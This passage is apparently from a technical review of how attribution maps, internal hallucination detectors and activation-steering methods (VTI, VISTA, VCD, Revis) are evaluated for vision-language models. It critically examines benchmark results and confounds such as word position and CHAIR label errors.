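Rollout did worse than raw attention in every column, the reverse of what Abnar and Zuidema found on their six-layer text model. Its negative insertion score means restoring the patches it ranked highest made the response less likely than it was with the blurred image.

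GLIMPSE scored highest among the automatic methods, but the human maps scored higher throughout. People drew those maps without access to Qwen2.5-VL. A good score therefore shows that the marked regions matter for the response, but a method can get one without recovering anything about the model's computation.

The table also has no random ranking, so it can't show whether rollout is better than chance. *AnswerMap* included one in a similar test on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. It greyed out the eighth of the image that each map ranked highest and counted how many correct answers changed. Rollout changed 9.5% of them, attention from the best layer changed 18.8%, and Chefer and colleagues' rule changed 36.8%. Greying out random regions changed 8.2%, so rollout was barely better than chance on this test.

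The evidence for VaLSe's maps is much weaker. Chen and colleagues compared them with late-layer attention and with Grad-CAM on the vision encoder, using eight samples from LLaVA-1.5. Insertion curves rose earlier for VaLSe and attention than for Grad-CAM, but the curves showed no consistent trend as patches were removed or restored. They attribute this mainly to the words before the target and possibly to the size of the language model. Eight samples with erratic curves are too few to support their conclusion that VaLSe is more stable than single-layer attention and often better.

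### Masked images and missing effects

A photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in the training data. If "oranges" becomes less probable, the cause may be the missing fruit, or the holes themselves may have disrupted the prediction. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) discusses the same problem for text models, along with a softer test that keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score.

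The softer test introduced its own bias. Suppose one map gives three tokens the scores 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. Both maps rank the tokens identically, but the test keeps 1.3 tokens on average with the first and 2.0 with the second. The second map can look better at preserving the answer just because less of the input is removed. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each map's scores to a power chosen so that the test keeps the same expected share of the input for every map.

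With images, a simple precaution is to repeat the test with another fill. *AnswerMap* found similar results on TextVQA when it blurred instead of greying, with Chefer and colleagues' rule going from 36.8% to 36.5% and attention from 18.8% to 19.3%. Similar results make an artefact of the fill less likely, though both fills could share one.

Sometimes removing parts of the image has almost no effect. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and Walter (2026) removed a substantial share of the image tokens and saw only a slight drop on a widely used hallucination benchmark. A deletion test on such questions can hardly separate a good map from a bad one, and ignoring the image can even improve a model's score. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's study, LLaVA-RAD gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time. It was the only model in their main comparison whose attention correlated positively with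 the measured effects of hiding patches (0.137), but those effects were close to zero.

### Words that give the target away

Deletion tests usually keep the response fixed, so the model can still predict a word from the earlier text after the relevant part of the image is hidden. Suppose the caption reads "a bowl of oranges next to a knife. The oranges are ripe." Hiding the bowl might lower the probability of the first "oranges" from 0.60 to 0.15, but that of the second only from 0.80 to 0.74. A map that correctly traces the second "oranges" to the bowl would then get a poor score.

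Researchers can reduce this effect by scoring only the first token of an object's first mention. They can also hide the region and let the model answer again, as *AnswerMap* does. This suits short answers, but in a long caption the model may drop "oranges" because it has phrased the sentence differently. Shen's average over a whole response includes many tokens that the text already determines, and these can obscure the few that depend on the image.

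### Methods that optimise their own test

EAGLE's high scores on the curves have a simple mathematical explanation. Chen, Guo and colleagues define its goal as finding the order π of regions with the largest total of *F*, the sum of the insight and necessity scores, over all steps. For one token, dividing that total by the number of regions gives

$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{r=1}^{|V|} F(\pi_{:r}) \approx \text{insertion area} + (1 - \text{deletion area})$$

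EAGLE's insight scores are points on the insertion curve, and its necessity scores come from the deletion curve. It therefore optimizes almost exactly what the test measures, and iGOS++ does much the same.

A search that finds a small set of regions with a large effect still shows something real about the model's behaviour on those altered images. But it may also find combinations that work only because the altered image is strange, such as a few fragments that happen to resemble an orange. EAGLE and iGOS++ therefore need tests that differ from their objectives, for example by using a different fill and dividing the image differently.

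*AnswerMap* has a milder form of the problem. The method shows the model one horizontal or vertical band of the image at a time, asks whether the object is in it, and combines the answers into a map. One of its two tests checks whether the map is high where the same model points when asked to locate the object. Both the map and the test rely on the model's ability to find a named object, so high agreement is expected. The deletion test is less closely tied to the method. In that test, *AnswerMap*'s maps changed 53.4% of answers, compared with 48.8% for occlusion, which greys out one cell at a time and so resembles the test most.

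### The pointing game

The pointing game counts a hit when a map's highest-scoring point lies inside the box or outline that annotators drew around the object. An outline is stricter because the corners of a box often contain background. Larger objects are easier to hit by chance. If an object fills 60% of the image, a random point hits it 60% of the time. A single bright attention sink can cause a miss even when the rest of the map is accurate.

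A hit is better evidence that a map is plausible than that it is faithful. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's study, gradient-weighted attention maps from one fine-tuned version of MedGemma did well on plausibility but poorly on faithfulness. They hit the radiologists' outlines 39.7% of the time, 17.1 points more than shuffled maps. This was slightly better than Grad-CAM on DenseNet, an ordinary X-ray classifier used as a positive control (37.5%, a gain of 12.5 points). On another set of X-rays, however, the MedGemma maps had a correlation of −0.189 with the effects of hiding each patch.

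*WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split between how well maps overlap an object's outline and how they score on deletion and insertion. In tests of GLM-4.6V on PASCAL VOC photographs, TAM's maps overlapped the named objects more than those of the five other existing methods, but came last on both deletion and insertion.

A hallucinated object has no outline in the image, so hallucination research can use the pointing game only on words that correctly name an object. For those words, the model has probably used the object, and the game tests whether a method can find it.

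### Agreement with people

Comparing maps with human gaze or hand-drawn attention has the same limit, and the result depends heavily on the mapping method. Shen, Xing and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.20 between their iGOS++ maps and human attention on VQA-HAT, and concluded that models look at different places than people do. GLIMPSE's correlation on the same dataset was +0.25. The two papers used different models and perhaps different questions, but the opposite signs are reason enough not to generalize either figure to all vision-language models.

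A poor match may also result from a flaw in the map. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared models with people searching a scene for an object. Maps built from the attention weights of Qwen and Gemma matched the human fixations less well than the models' final answers did.

People may not know what a correct map should look like, either. In TAM's evaluation, the correct map for a word like "a" is almost blank. But Wahba and colleagues found evidence that when models write an article, they already use the image region of the object they are about to name. In one caption that begins "A woman", the map for "A" highlights the woman. A map that people would reject can still pass their test, in which they hide the region marked for one article and check whether this harms the model's prediction of the following noun more than hiding regions marked for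 other articles does.

### Stability under small changes

Liang and colleagues argue that a useful map should be stable when someone resizes the photograph or pads its edges. To check this for "oranges", one can add a thin border, remake the map, align it with the original and compare the highest-ranked regions. The word's probability should be about the same in both versions. If the probability stays at 0.60 but the bright area moves from the bowl to the wall, there is good reason to doubt the method.

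A map that changes when the image is padded isn't necessarily wrong, because padding moves the borders between patches and so changes the model's input. The model may have used different evidence the second time. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) points out that a stable map isn't necessarily faithful either. For example, a map that always marks the centre is perfectly stable, even when the model used evidence elsewhere in the image.

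### Comparisons of many methods

Recent comparisons differ on which methods work best, and sometimes on whether any work. Wahba and colleagues tested their own method, WISH, and six others on six models. For each attention head, WISH estimates how much a word's score would drop if that head could not attend to the image. It then builds the map from only the most influential heads. The table gives deletion results for two of the models. The scores here measure lost log-probability, so higher is better.

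| Method | Qwen3-VL, ImageNet | Qwen3-VL, VQAv2 | GLM-4.6V, ImageNet | GLM-4.6V, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 1.09 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 1.14 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.32 |
| Chefer-CAM | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 1.26 |
| DEX-AR | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 1.24 |
| TAM | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| WISH | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 1.11 |

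On Qwen3-VL, raw attention tied for last when the target was an ImageNet class name, but it was the best of the older methods on VQAv2's questions. WISH scored best on both datasets for Qwen3-VL but on neither for GLM-4.6V. *AnswerMap* also found that results depended on the model. It measured how often the best layer's attention was higher at the cell the model pointed to than at a random cell. This happened 38% of the time for Qwen3-VL-4B, below the 50% expected by chance, and 63% of the time for the 8B version.

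Both papers introduce a competing method. Sadanandan and Behzadan, who had no method of their own to promote, report the most negative results. They hid each of 256 image patches in turn, recorded how much MedGemma's preference for its answer changed, and correlated those changes with six kinds of map. For the base model, the correlations were −0.276 for integrated gradients, −0.263 for raw attention, −0.257 for rollout, −0.243 for gradient-weighted attention, −0.059 for Winsor-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) and 0.010 for RISE.

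Hiding single patches is an imperfect test, because a large finding on an X-ray is still visible when one patch is hidden. Attention's correlation was also slightly positive (0.061) on a second set of X-rays. The contrast with ordinary classifiers is weaker than the paper suggests. DenseNet's maps beat random ones on insertion by only 0.024, and the differences for the vision-language models reached the same size. The study shows that a method that did well elsewhere still needs to be tested on the model and kind of question at hand. It covers yes/no questions about chest X-rays, so it doesn't show that maps fail on everyday photographs.

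## Using maps to diagnose wrong answers

A map that passes these tests can help explain a single error. Suppose a user doubts the word "knife" in the kitchen caption. The model may have misread something in the photograph or guessed from the text, or the user may have overlooked a real knife.

### Checking a suspect word

A researcher can start with the log-likelihood ratio. In the earlier example, the ratio for "knife" was only 0.18, which suggests that the answer came from the language prior. But the model could produce the same ratio by mistaking a spoon for a knife, so it makes sense to draw the map anyway.

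Suppose the map for "knife" is brightest over the spoon. The researcher crops that area from the original photograph, enlarges it and finds a spoon handle but no knife. The researcher then masks the handle and feeds in the same caption again. If the probability of "knife" falls from 0.42 to 0.12, but masking an equally large piece of counter only lowers it to 0.41, the model was relying on the handle. The researcher should also let the model write a new caption, because "knife" may disappear from one sentence and return in the next. Unlike EAGLE's method of correcting answers by deleting regions, this check doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance.

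The crop and the masking test together suggest an explanation:

| What the crop shows | "Knife" after masking the region | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A knife | Much less probable | The word was correct |
| A spoon handle | Much less probable | The model misread the handle |
| A cutting board | Much less probable | The model inferred a knife from a related object |
| Nothing relevant | About as probable as before | The word came from the language prior, or the map missed the evidence |

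In the last case, the researcher can mask other regions one at a time. If none of them matters and the ratio for the whole image is also low, the language prior is the best explanation.

### Words that CHAIR marks as hallucinated

Chen and colleagues inspected maps and crops for words that CHAIR had marked as hallucinated in LLaVA-1.5's captions, and they describe four kinds of such words. One photograph contained no teddy bears, and the model had used that name for other toy animals. In another, the model wrongly reported a cell phone, and the map highlighted the Apple logo on a laptop, an association that Chen and colleagues consider understandable.

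The other two kinds cast doubt on the benchmark. One map for "bench" highlighted a small, blurred shape on the grass that might or might not be a bench. Another map highlighted a plainly visible handbag that the annotators had not labeled, although handbags are among CHAIR's object types.

These are selected examples, and Chen and colleagues don't count how often each kind occurs. The examples show that CHAIR can penalize correct words, but not how much of a model's error rate comes from faulty labels. They also lack the masking step, so the logo is a plausible but unconfirmed cause of "cell phone". VaLSe's steering reduced all four kinds of flagged word, so a model can improve its CHAIR score partly by no longer mentioning objects that are in the image, such as the handbag.

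CHAIR also matches words without regard to context, so it can count the colour orange as a fruit. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) excluded "orange" and other objects that CHAIR consistently misjudged. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) found significant noise in both CHAIR and Object HalBench, which combines COCO's labels with a GPT model. It also found that gains in CHAIR depend strongly on which types of hallucination the benchmark can detect.

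### Correct guesses and misleading evidence

A model can also give a correct answer for the wrong reason. When Chen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 how many clocks an image contained, it correctly answered "two", but the map for that word didn't highlight the clocks. They conclude that the model relied on its language prior. The map may instead have missed the evidence the model used, and masking one of the clocks would help distinguish these explanations. If the model still answered "two", it was probably guessing.

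In another example, a picture of a cat had the word "Dog" printed on it. When the model gave the wrong answer, the map was bright over the word. When asked for a description instead, the model correctly identified the cat, and the map highlighted the cat's face and stripes as well as the word. A region can therefore be bright on the map without determining the model's answer.

Maps can also suggest what a model neglected. Shen asked Qwen2.5-VL which sex used a restroom, and it answered that both did. The urinal in the image showed that the right answer was "male", but GLIMPSE's map highlighted the sinks more. In a room lit by the sun, the model named the ceiling light as the light source, and the map barely highlighted the bright window. Shen interprets both errors as a bias towards common or prominent objects. Two images are weak evidence of a general bias, but the explanation can be tested.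 If it is right, hiding the sinks should make "male" more probable.

When a model hallucinated "noodles" while describing several dishes, GLIMPSE highlighted food with no visible noodles. The map narrows down where to look, but the highlighted area alone can't show whether the model misidentified that food or guessed.

### Saliency from earlier words

These cases show how a diagnosis works, but not whether internal signals separate wrong words from right ones in general. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, propose such a signal, LVLMs-Saliency. It measures the influence of the model's earlier output words, whereas the maps above measure the influence of the image. For each attention head *h* in layer *l*, it multiplies the attention weights by their gradients and takes absolute values:

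$$S^{l,h} = \left|A^{l,h} \odot \nabla A^{l,h}\right|$$

It then combines the heads and normalizes the result within each layer. In one Qwen2-VL caption, saliency from the preceding words was high for the correct word "wallpaper" but dropped sharply for the hallucinated word "blue". The attention maps for the two words looked much alike.

Zhang and colleagues then examined about 12,000 tokens from three models, with people labelling the hallucinations. On LLaVA-1.5, the average saliency from the preceding token was 0.472 for correct tokens and 0.193 for hallucinated ones. The gap was similar on Qwen2-VL (0.664 against 0.355) and InternVL (0.508 against 0.224). Of the tokens in the lowest tenth of the saliency scale, 68–76% were hallucinated, compared with 18–28% in the highest tenth.

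These results are hard to reconcile. For LLaVA-1.5, the top tenth of the scale begins about eight standard deviations above the average for hallucinated tokens, so hardly any of those tokens should fall there. Either the scores have very long tails or the two analyses use different scales. Zhang and colleagues also show a hallucinated word with high saliency, which they attribute to overconfidence. They do not report detection accuracy.

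They interpret low saliency as the model forgetting what it has written. *PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025) suggests nearly the opposite, that hallucinating models rely too much on their earlier words. Its score adds up the raw attention from an object word to earlier output words in the model's first layer, and it is higher for hallucinated words. The measurements can both be right, because a word can place a lot of attention on earlier text without its probability being sensitive to those weights, but the explanations are harder to reconcile.

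Hoang-Xuan and colleagues support their claim with a test similar to the log-likelihood ratio. They kept the text fixed, replaced the photograph with other images and measured the average change in the object word's logit. The logit tended to drop less for hallucinated words. Using this change to detect hallucinations gave an AUROC of 76.6% for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO, compared with 84.2% for attention to earlier words. AUROC is the chance that a random hallucinated word is scored as more likely to be hallucinated than a random correct one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

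### Image attention before the softmax

Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, find a signal in attention to the image. Their method, BRACS, steers the model when this signal falls below a threshold. An attention head compares a query vector *q*, computed from the current hidden state, with a key vector *k* for each available position. Softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights. BRACS averages the scores for the image tokens before that step:

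$$h_l(x_t) = \frac{1}{H\,|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{m=1}^{H}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{I}} \frac{\langle q_m(x_t), k_m(j)\rangle}{\sqrt{d_m}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the hidden state, $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of image tokens, $H$ is the number of heads, and $d_m$ is the dimension of each head's vectors.

Jana and colleagues measured this score for about 3,000 object words in 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5 and divided the words by score into nine equal groups. About 28% of the words in the lowest-scoring group were hallucinated, compared with 9–12% in the higher-scoring groups. They report no AUROC, but these percentages suggest that the score is a weak detector. Even if all eight other groups were in the 9–12% range, flagging the lowest group would catch only about a quarter of the hallucinated words, and about 72% of the flagged words would be correct.

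This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' observation that attention maps look the same for right and wrong words. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so BRACS's score can change while the attention weights stay the same. For example, if image tokens score −4 and text tokens −2, lowering every score by 1 leaves the weights unchanged but lowers BRACS's score from −4 to −5. Zhang and colleagues also focused on links between output words, while Jana and colleagues measured links to the image. A difference in averages over thousands of words may also be invisible in any one map.

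The BRACS score averages over the whole image, so a word that draws on an irrelevant wall can score as well as one that draws on the right object. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) instead uses the entropy of a word's attention over the image patches, which measures how scattered that attention is.

### The effect of word position

Image attention may predict hallucination partly because both change over the course of a caption. In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-1.5's captions of 5,000 COCO images. Attention to the image fell as captions went on, and hallucinated objects tended to appear late, so correct words received more image attention overall. But at most positions in the caption, hallucinated words received at least as much as correct ones.

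Invented numbers show how this reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, can happen:

| | Early in the caption | Late in the caption | Share of words that come early | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct words | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated words | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

Repetition has a similar effect. The first mention of an object depends more on the image than later mentions do, and captions repeat correct objects more often. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the gap largely disappeared.

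Jana and colleagues don't report a comparison of words at the same position, so the same effect could explain part of their result. The effect may be smaller for their score, because attention weights on the image tend to shrink as the text gets longer, while scores before the softmax don't have to. Settling this would require comparing words at the same position.

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested how well position alone detects hallucinations. Their results include these AUROC scores, in percent:

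| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen3-VL 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability of the word | 72.4 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 70.3 |
| Uncertainty about the next word | 73.4 | 68.5 | 67.3 | 71.9 |
| Logit lens on image patches | 78.6 | 69.1 | 69.8 | 76.2 |
| Similarity to image patches (Contextual Lens) | 79.3 | 67.4 | 53.9 | 73.2 |
| Similarity to patches and prompt (GLSim) | 83.5 | 64.7 | 80.2 | 79.5 |
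| Attention to the image (SVAR) | 81.1 | 79.3 | 76.2 | 81.3 |
| Attention to earlier output words (PAS) | 84.0 | 77.1 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| Position in the caption | 83.4 | 73.9 | 72.2 | 79.7 |
| Position divided by caption length | 84.7 | 74.2 | 72.7 | 80.5 |

An object's position in the text does nearly as well as the best internal signals on average, although it uses neither the image nor the words. To check whether the detectors depend on position, Chen, Yang and colleagues removed the sentences before an object or replaced them with uninformative text. On LLaVA-1.5 13B, the change in position accounted for about 93% of the drop in SVAR's score and 98% of the drop in PAS's.

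The researchers also replaced the photograph with a grey image while keeping the caption. SVAR and PAS detected hallucinations almost as well as before, though SVAR is supposed to measure attention to the image. The logit lens and both measures of the model's output probabilities fell to chance or below, so those methods depend on the photograph. When the researchers asked the model to describe the smallest or least obvious objects first, hallucinations came earlier and SVAR and PAS dropped to near chance.

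### Combining signals

Some of the weaker signals add information. On LLaVA-1.5 13B, a classifier that combined position with all seven detectors reached an AUROC of 89%, six points above position alone.

HaloProbe, Zohrabi and colleagues' detector, keeps position and repetition separate from the internal signals during training. One network learns from attention in individual heads and the model's confidence, using data balanced so that position and repetition can't predict the label. A smaller network learns how often words are correct at each position and repetition count. If *f* and *g* are their estimates that a word is correct, the combined estimate is

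$$p = \frac{fg}{fg + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

For example, if *f* = 0.4 and *g* = 0.9, *p* is about 0.86. So a fairly suspicious internal signal may not be enough to flag a word early in the caption, where most words are correct.

On LLaVA-1.5, HaloProbe reached an AUROC of 93.5% and an accuracy of 90.0%, though calling every word correct would give an accuracy of over 84%. Its reported precision and recall imply that it catches about three in five hallucinated words, and that about a quarter of the words it flags are not hallucinated. CHAIR supplied the labels for both training and testing, so flagging the word "handbag" would count as a success even if the image contained a handbag that was missing from the labels.

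## Building and applying a steering direction

Steering goes beyond detecting a probable error, such as "knife" in a caption. It aims to prevent such errors by changing the model's hidden states as it generates text. Most steering methods measure how hidden states differ between good and bad cases, then push new hidden states towards the good ones, without using attribution maps.

### The basic recipe

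A researcher collects pairs of inputs that differ in one property. A pair might use the same photograph twice, once with a correct caption and once with a caption that mentions objects not in the photograph. The researcher runs the model on both inputs, records the hidden state at the last token of each, and subtracts the state for the false caption from the state for the correct one.

Suppose hidden states have only two components, and three pairs give the differences (3, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 2). The simplest steering direction is their mean, (2, 1). Averaging cancels much of what is specific to one photograph and keeps what the pairs share.

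An alternative is the first principal component, the single direction that best fits all the differences. Here it is about (0.93, 0.36), close to the direction of the mean, (0.89, 0.45), but it has no natural sign or length, so the researcher has to choose both. Standard principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean first, which in this example would give (0.71, −0.71). That direction describes how the pairs differ from one another and misses most of what they share.

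During generation, the program adds the direction $v_l$ to the hidden state at each chosen layer *l*, multiplied by the steering strength λ. Some methods then rescale the result to the original length:

$$\tilde h_l = h_l + \lambda v_l, \qquad \hat h_l = \tilde h_l \,\frac{\lVert h_l \rVert}{\lVert \tilde h_l \rVert}$$

With λ = 1, the state (3, 4) becomes (5, 5), and its length grows from 5 to 7.07. Rescaling it to its original length gives (3.54, 3.54), so the second component ends up smaller than it started, even though steering had raised it. Together, the two steps turn the state towards the steering direction without making it longer. Rescaling keeps the input to later layers at its usual size, but it doesn't prevent oversteering. At a very high strength, every state of length 5 would end up near (4.47, 2.24), whatever the photograph showed.

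### Pairs, places and strengths

Caption pairs target the error directly, but the captions may also differ in other ways. In one published pair, the correct caption has about 130 words and the false one about 80, so the direction may partly encode length or style. Contrasting image inputs, such as a photograph and no photograph, requires no written captions and gives a direction that strengthens whatever the model took from the image. This could help if "knife" came from the language prior, but it could worsen the error if the model had misread the spoon.

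Steering the vision encoder changes the visual tokens before the language model receives them, which makes sense if those tokens are unreliable. Steering the language model can counteract the language prior. Changes applied at every layer accumulate, so each one has to be small. A change at a single late layer disturbs less of the computation, but few layers remain to process it.

Steering at a fixed strength is simple, but it also alters words that were already correct. A method can instead steer only when a signal suggests an error, but this requires a reliable signal and a threshold. Some methods use attribution maps to make these choices.

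### VTI: steering the vision encoder and the language model

Visual and Textual Intervention (VTI) steers both the vision and language parts of the model. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, Liu, Ye and Zou (2025) observed that about 15% of vision features varied considerably when they added mild noise to an image. Averaging the features of many noisy copies reduced hallucination, while noise without averaging tended to increase it. But averaging requires many passes through the encoder for every image and loses detail, so VTI estimates the effect of averaging once and reuses that estimate.

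For each example image, VTI hides random patches in *m* = 50 different ways and computes

$$\Delta_{l,t} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h_{l,t}^{(i)} - h_{l,t}$$

where $h_{l,t}^{(i)}$ is the state at layer *l* and position *t* for masked copy *i*, and $h_{l,t}$ is the state for the original image. The first principal component over all example images is the visual direction. VTI adds it at every layer and position of the vision encoder. The textual direction comes from pairs of correct and false captions, with GPT-3.5 helping to create the false ones, and VTI adds it at every layer of the language model. The same directions serve for all images and tasks.

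Some settings are unclear. The paper gives the number of examples as 50 in one place and 80 in another. It also sets the mask ratio to 0.99. If that means 99% of the image is hidden in each copy, the copies are almost blank, and their average would be a poor estimate of stable features.

On detailed captions by LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues found:

| Version | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Object recall | Average length |
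|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 51.0 | 15.2 | 75.2 | 102.2 |
| Visual direction only | 43.2 | 12.7 | 78.6 | 93.4 |
| Textual direction only | 41.0 | 12.9 | 78.3 | 92.2 |
| Both | 35.8 | 11.1 | 76.8 | 93.8 |

Each direction helped on its own, and combining them helped more. Captions became about 8% shorter, but recall didn't fall, so the model wasn't just leaving out objects. Higher strengths reduced CHAIR-S further, to 21.8% with both strengths at 0.8, compared with 57.4% without steering. Liu and colleagues don't report recall for that experiment.

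On MMHal-Bench, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 61.5% to 51.0% with the first principal component and to 58.0% with a simple average. The benchmark has 96 questions, so the two versions differ by six or seven answers, which is weak evidence for preferring PCA.

VTI's gains on POPE depend on the baseline. Liu and colleagues report that VTI raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy from 79.8% to 86.5%. *REVIS* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared VTI with an unmodified model that always picks the most likely word, and found average accuracies of 84.9% with VTI and 85.6% without it. VTI still improved captions on LLaVA-1.5, where CHAIR-S fell from 54% to 35%. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL, however, CHAIR-S rose from 31% to 35%, and the score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, dropped from 70.2 to 56.4. Wu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, but their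 results suggest that VTI's settings don't transfer well between models.

### VISTA: a new direction for each image

VISTA computes its steering direction from the image that the model is about to describe. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Life of Tokens*, based VISTA on three observations about captions of 500 COCO images. They had GPT-4o list the objects that each caption mentioned correctly, invented or left out. They used the logit lens to track how highly the model ranked each object's name at every layer and generation step.

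Names of visible objects fell in the ranking as the caption went on, while names of invented objects rose. Li, Shi and colleagues interpret this as visual information fading as the text's influence grows. But a correct name also becomes less likely once the caption has used it, and invented objects tend to appear late. Some of this pattern would therefore occur even without fading. The decline for visible objects that the caption never mentioned is better evidence of fading.

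Second, names of objects, attributes and relations ranked highest just before the last layer, which favoured words such as "a" and "this". Third, visible but unmentioned objects kept a rank of around 5,000 in a vocabulary of 32,000, which may mean that the model had recognized them. A comparison with absent objects that the caption also left out would make this interpretation more convincing, since "sink" may rank fairly high in any text about a kitchen.

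To counter the fading, VISTA runs the prompt once with the visual tokens and once without them, and subtracts the hidden states at the last token:

$$v_l = h_l^{\text{with image}} - h_l^{\text{without image}}$$

The method adds the steering vector at every layer for each new word and rescales the result to its original length. The steering strength for LLaVA-1.5 is 0.17. A second step uses the fact that object words peak before the final layer. It applies the unembedding matrix to the five layers before the last, averages the logits, and combines them with the final logits, weighting the average at 30% and the final logits at 70%.

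With the likeliest word chosen at each step, the caption scores were:

| Model | CHAIR-S, unmodified | CHAIR-S, VISTA | CHAIR-I, unmodified | CHAIR-I, VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46.4 | 20.4 | 12.1 | 6.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 35.2 | 19.8 | 10.7 | 6.0 |
| Shikra | 56.8 | 31.4 | 14.8 | 9.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 38.0 | 27.4 | 10.7 | 8.1 |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the steering vector. Mixing logits from five layers without the steering vector gave a CHAIR-S of 42.8%, apparently on LLaVA-1.5. Using only the second-to-last layer, where object words were supposed to peak, gave 62.0%, which is worse than no intervention. The benefit of mixing may therefore come from averaging several layers.

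POPE required a much lower strength of 0.01. Li, Shi and colleagues explain that visual information has no time to fade before a one-word answer. Average accuracy on LLaVA-1.5 rose only from 84.8% to 86.2%. So a user who wants both captions and short answers would have to change the strength with the task. An unsuitable strength clearly lowered F1 in captions too.

### Contrastive decoding: a similar comparison on the output

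Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) also compares the model's behaviour with and without a usable image, but it changes the output probabilities and leaves the hidden states alone. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, run the model on the photograph *I* and on a noisy copy $\tilde I$ at every step. The new probabilities are

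$$p_{\text{VCD}}(y) = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y \mid I) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y \mid \tilde I)\big]$$

Suppose "knife" has a logit of 2.0 with the photograph and 1.9 with the noisy copy, while "spoon" has 1.8 and 0.5. With α = 1, the default, "knife" gets 2 × 2.0 − 1.9 = 2.1 and "spoon" gets 2 × 1.8 − 0.5 = 3.1, so "spoon" now scores higher. Apart from a constant shared by all words, VCD adds α times the log-likelihood ratio to each word's score.

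The subtraction could also promote an absurd word that is very unlikely given the noisy image. VCD therefore keeps only words that are at least a tenth as probable as the most probable word given the original photograph.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that VCD's gains on POPE have little to do with reducing hallucination. LLaVA-1.5 answered "no" more often when given the noisy image, so subtracting the logits from that image pushed it towards "yes". On the random COCO questions, where the model had said "yes" too rarely, VCD raised the share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions about images from GQA, another dataset, the model already said "yes" too often. VCD raised the share of "yes" answers there from 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. A crude rule that answered "yes" whenever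 the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close reached 89.6% accuracy on the random COCO questions, higher than VCD.

A second problem is that the original experiments sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, so VCD's cutoff could raise accuracy just by removing unlikely answers. If "no" has a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, the cutoff removes "yes", so the model can't pick it by chance. On LLaVA-1.5, the cutoff alone came within 0.1 points of VCD's accuracy on GQA's popular and adversarial questions. On the random questions, it accounted for 1.6 points of VCD's 2.8-point gain, so Yin and colleagues go slightly too far in calling the gains entirely unrelated to hallucination.

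VCD also did poorly on captions. In their tests it raised CHAIR-S from 21.6% to 25.4%. The score rose from 46.4% to 47.4% in the VISTA paper and stayed at 51.0% in the VTI paper. VCD's second pass at every step also slowed LLaVA-1.5 from 35 to 17 tokens per second. With VISTA the model ran at 28, because VISTA needs the comparison only once.

### Revis: steering one late layer when needed

Revis, a method by Wu and colleagues, starts from a difference like VISTA's but averages it over 100 examples. The raw direction is the hidden state for a correct caption with the image minus the hidden state for the same caption without the image. Adding this direction reduced hallucination at low strengths, but at a strength of about 0.7 the model produced endless repetitions or empty answers, and CHAIR fell to zero because the captions no longer named any objects.

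Wu and colleagues blame a language prior contained in the raw direction. They estimate the prior without any image, by subtracting the state for a refusal, such as a statement that the model can't see a picture, from the state for a false caption. Revis then removes the part of the raw direction that points the same way:

$$v_{\text{vis}} = v_{\text{raw}} - \frac{v_{\text{raw}} \cdot v_{\text{prior}}}{\lVert v_{\text{prior}} \rVert^2}\, v_{\text{prior}}$$

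If $v_{\text{raw}}$ = (2, 1) and $v_{\text{prior}}$ = (1, 1), the result is (2, 1) − 1.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5), which is perpendicular to the prior.

The new direction is also much shorter, with a length of 0.71 instead of 2.24. The formulas don't restore its length, so the same strength setting steers the model less, which could account for part of the new direction's greater stability. The prior may also reflect more than guessing, because a false caption differs from a refusal partly by describing a scene, which a correct caption also does.

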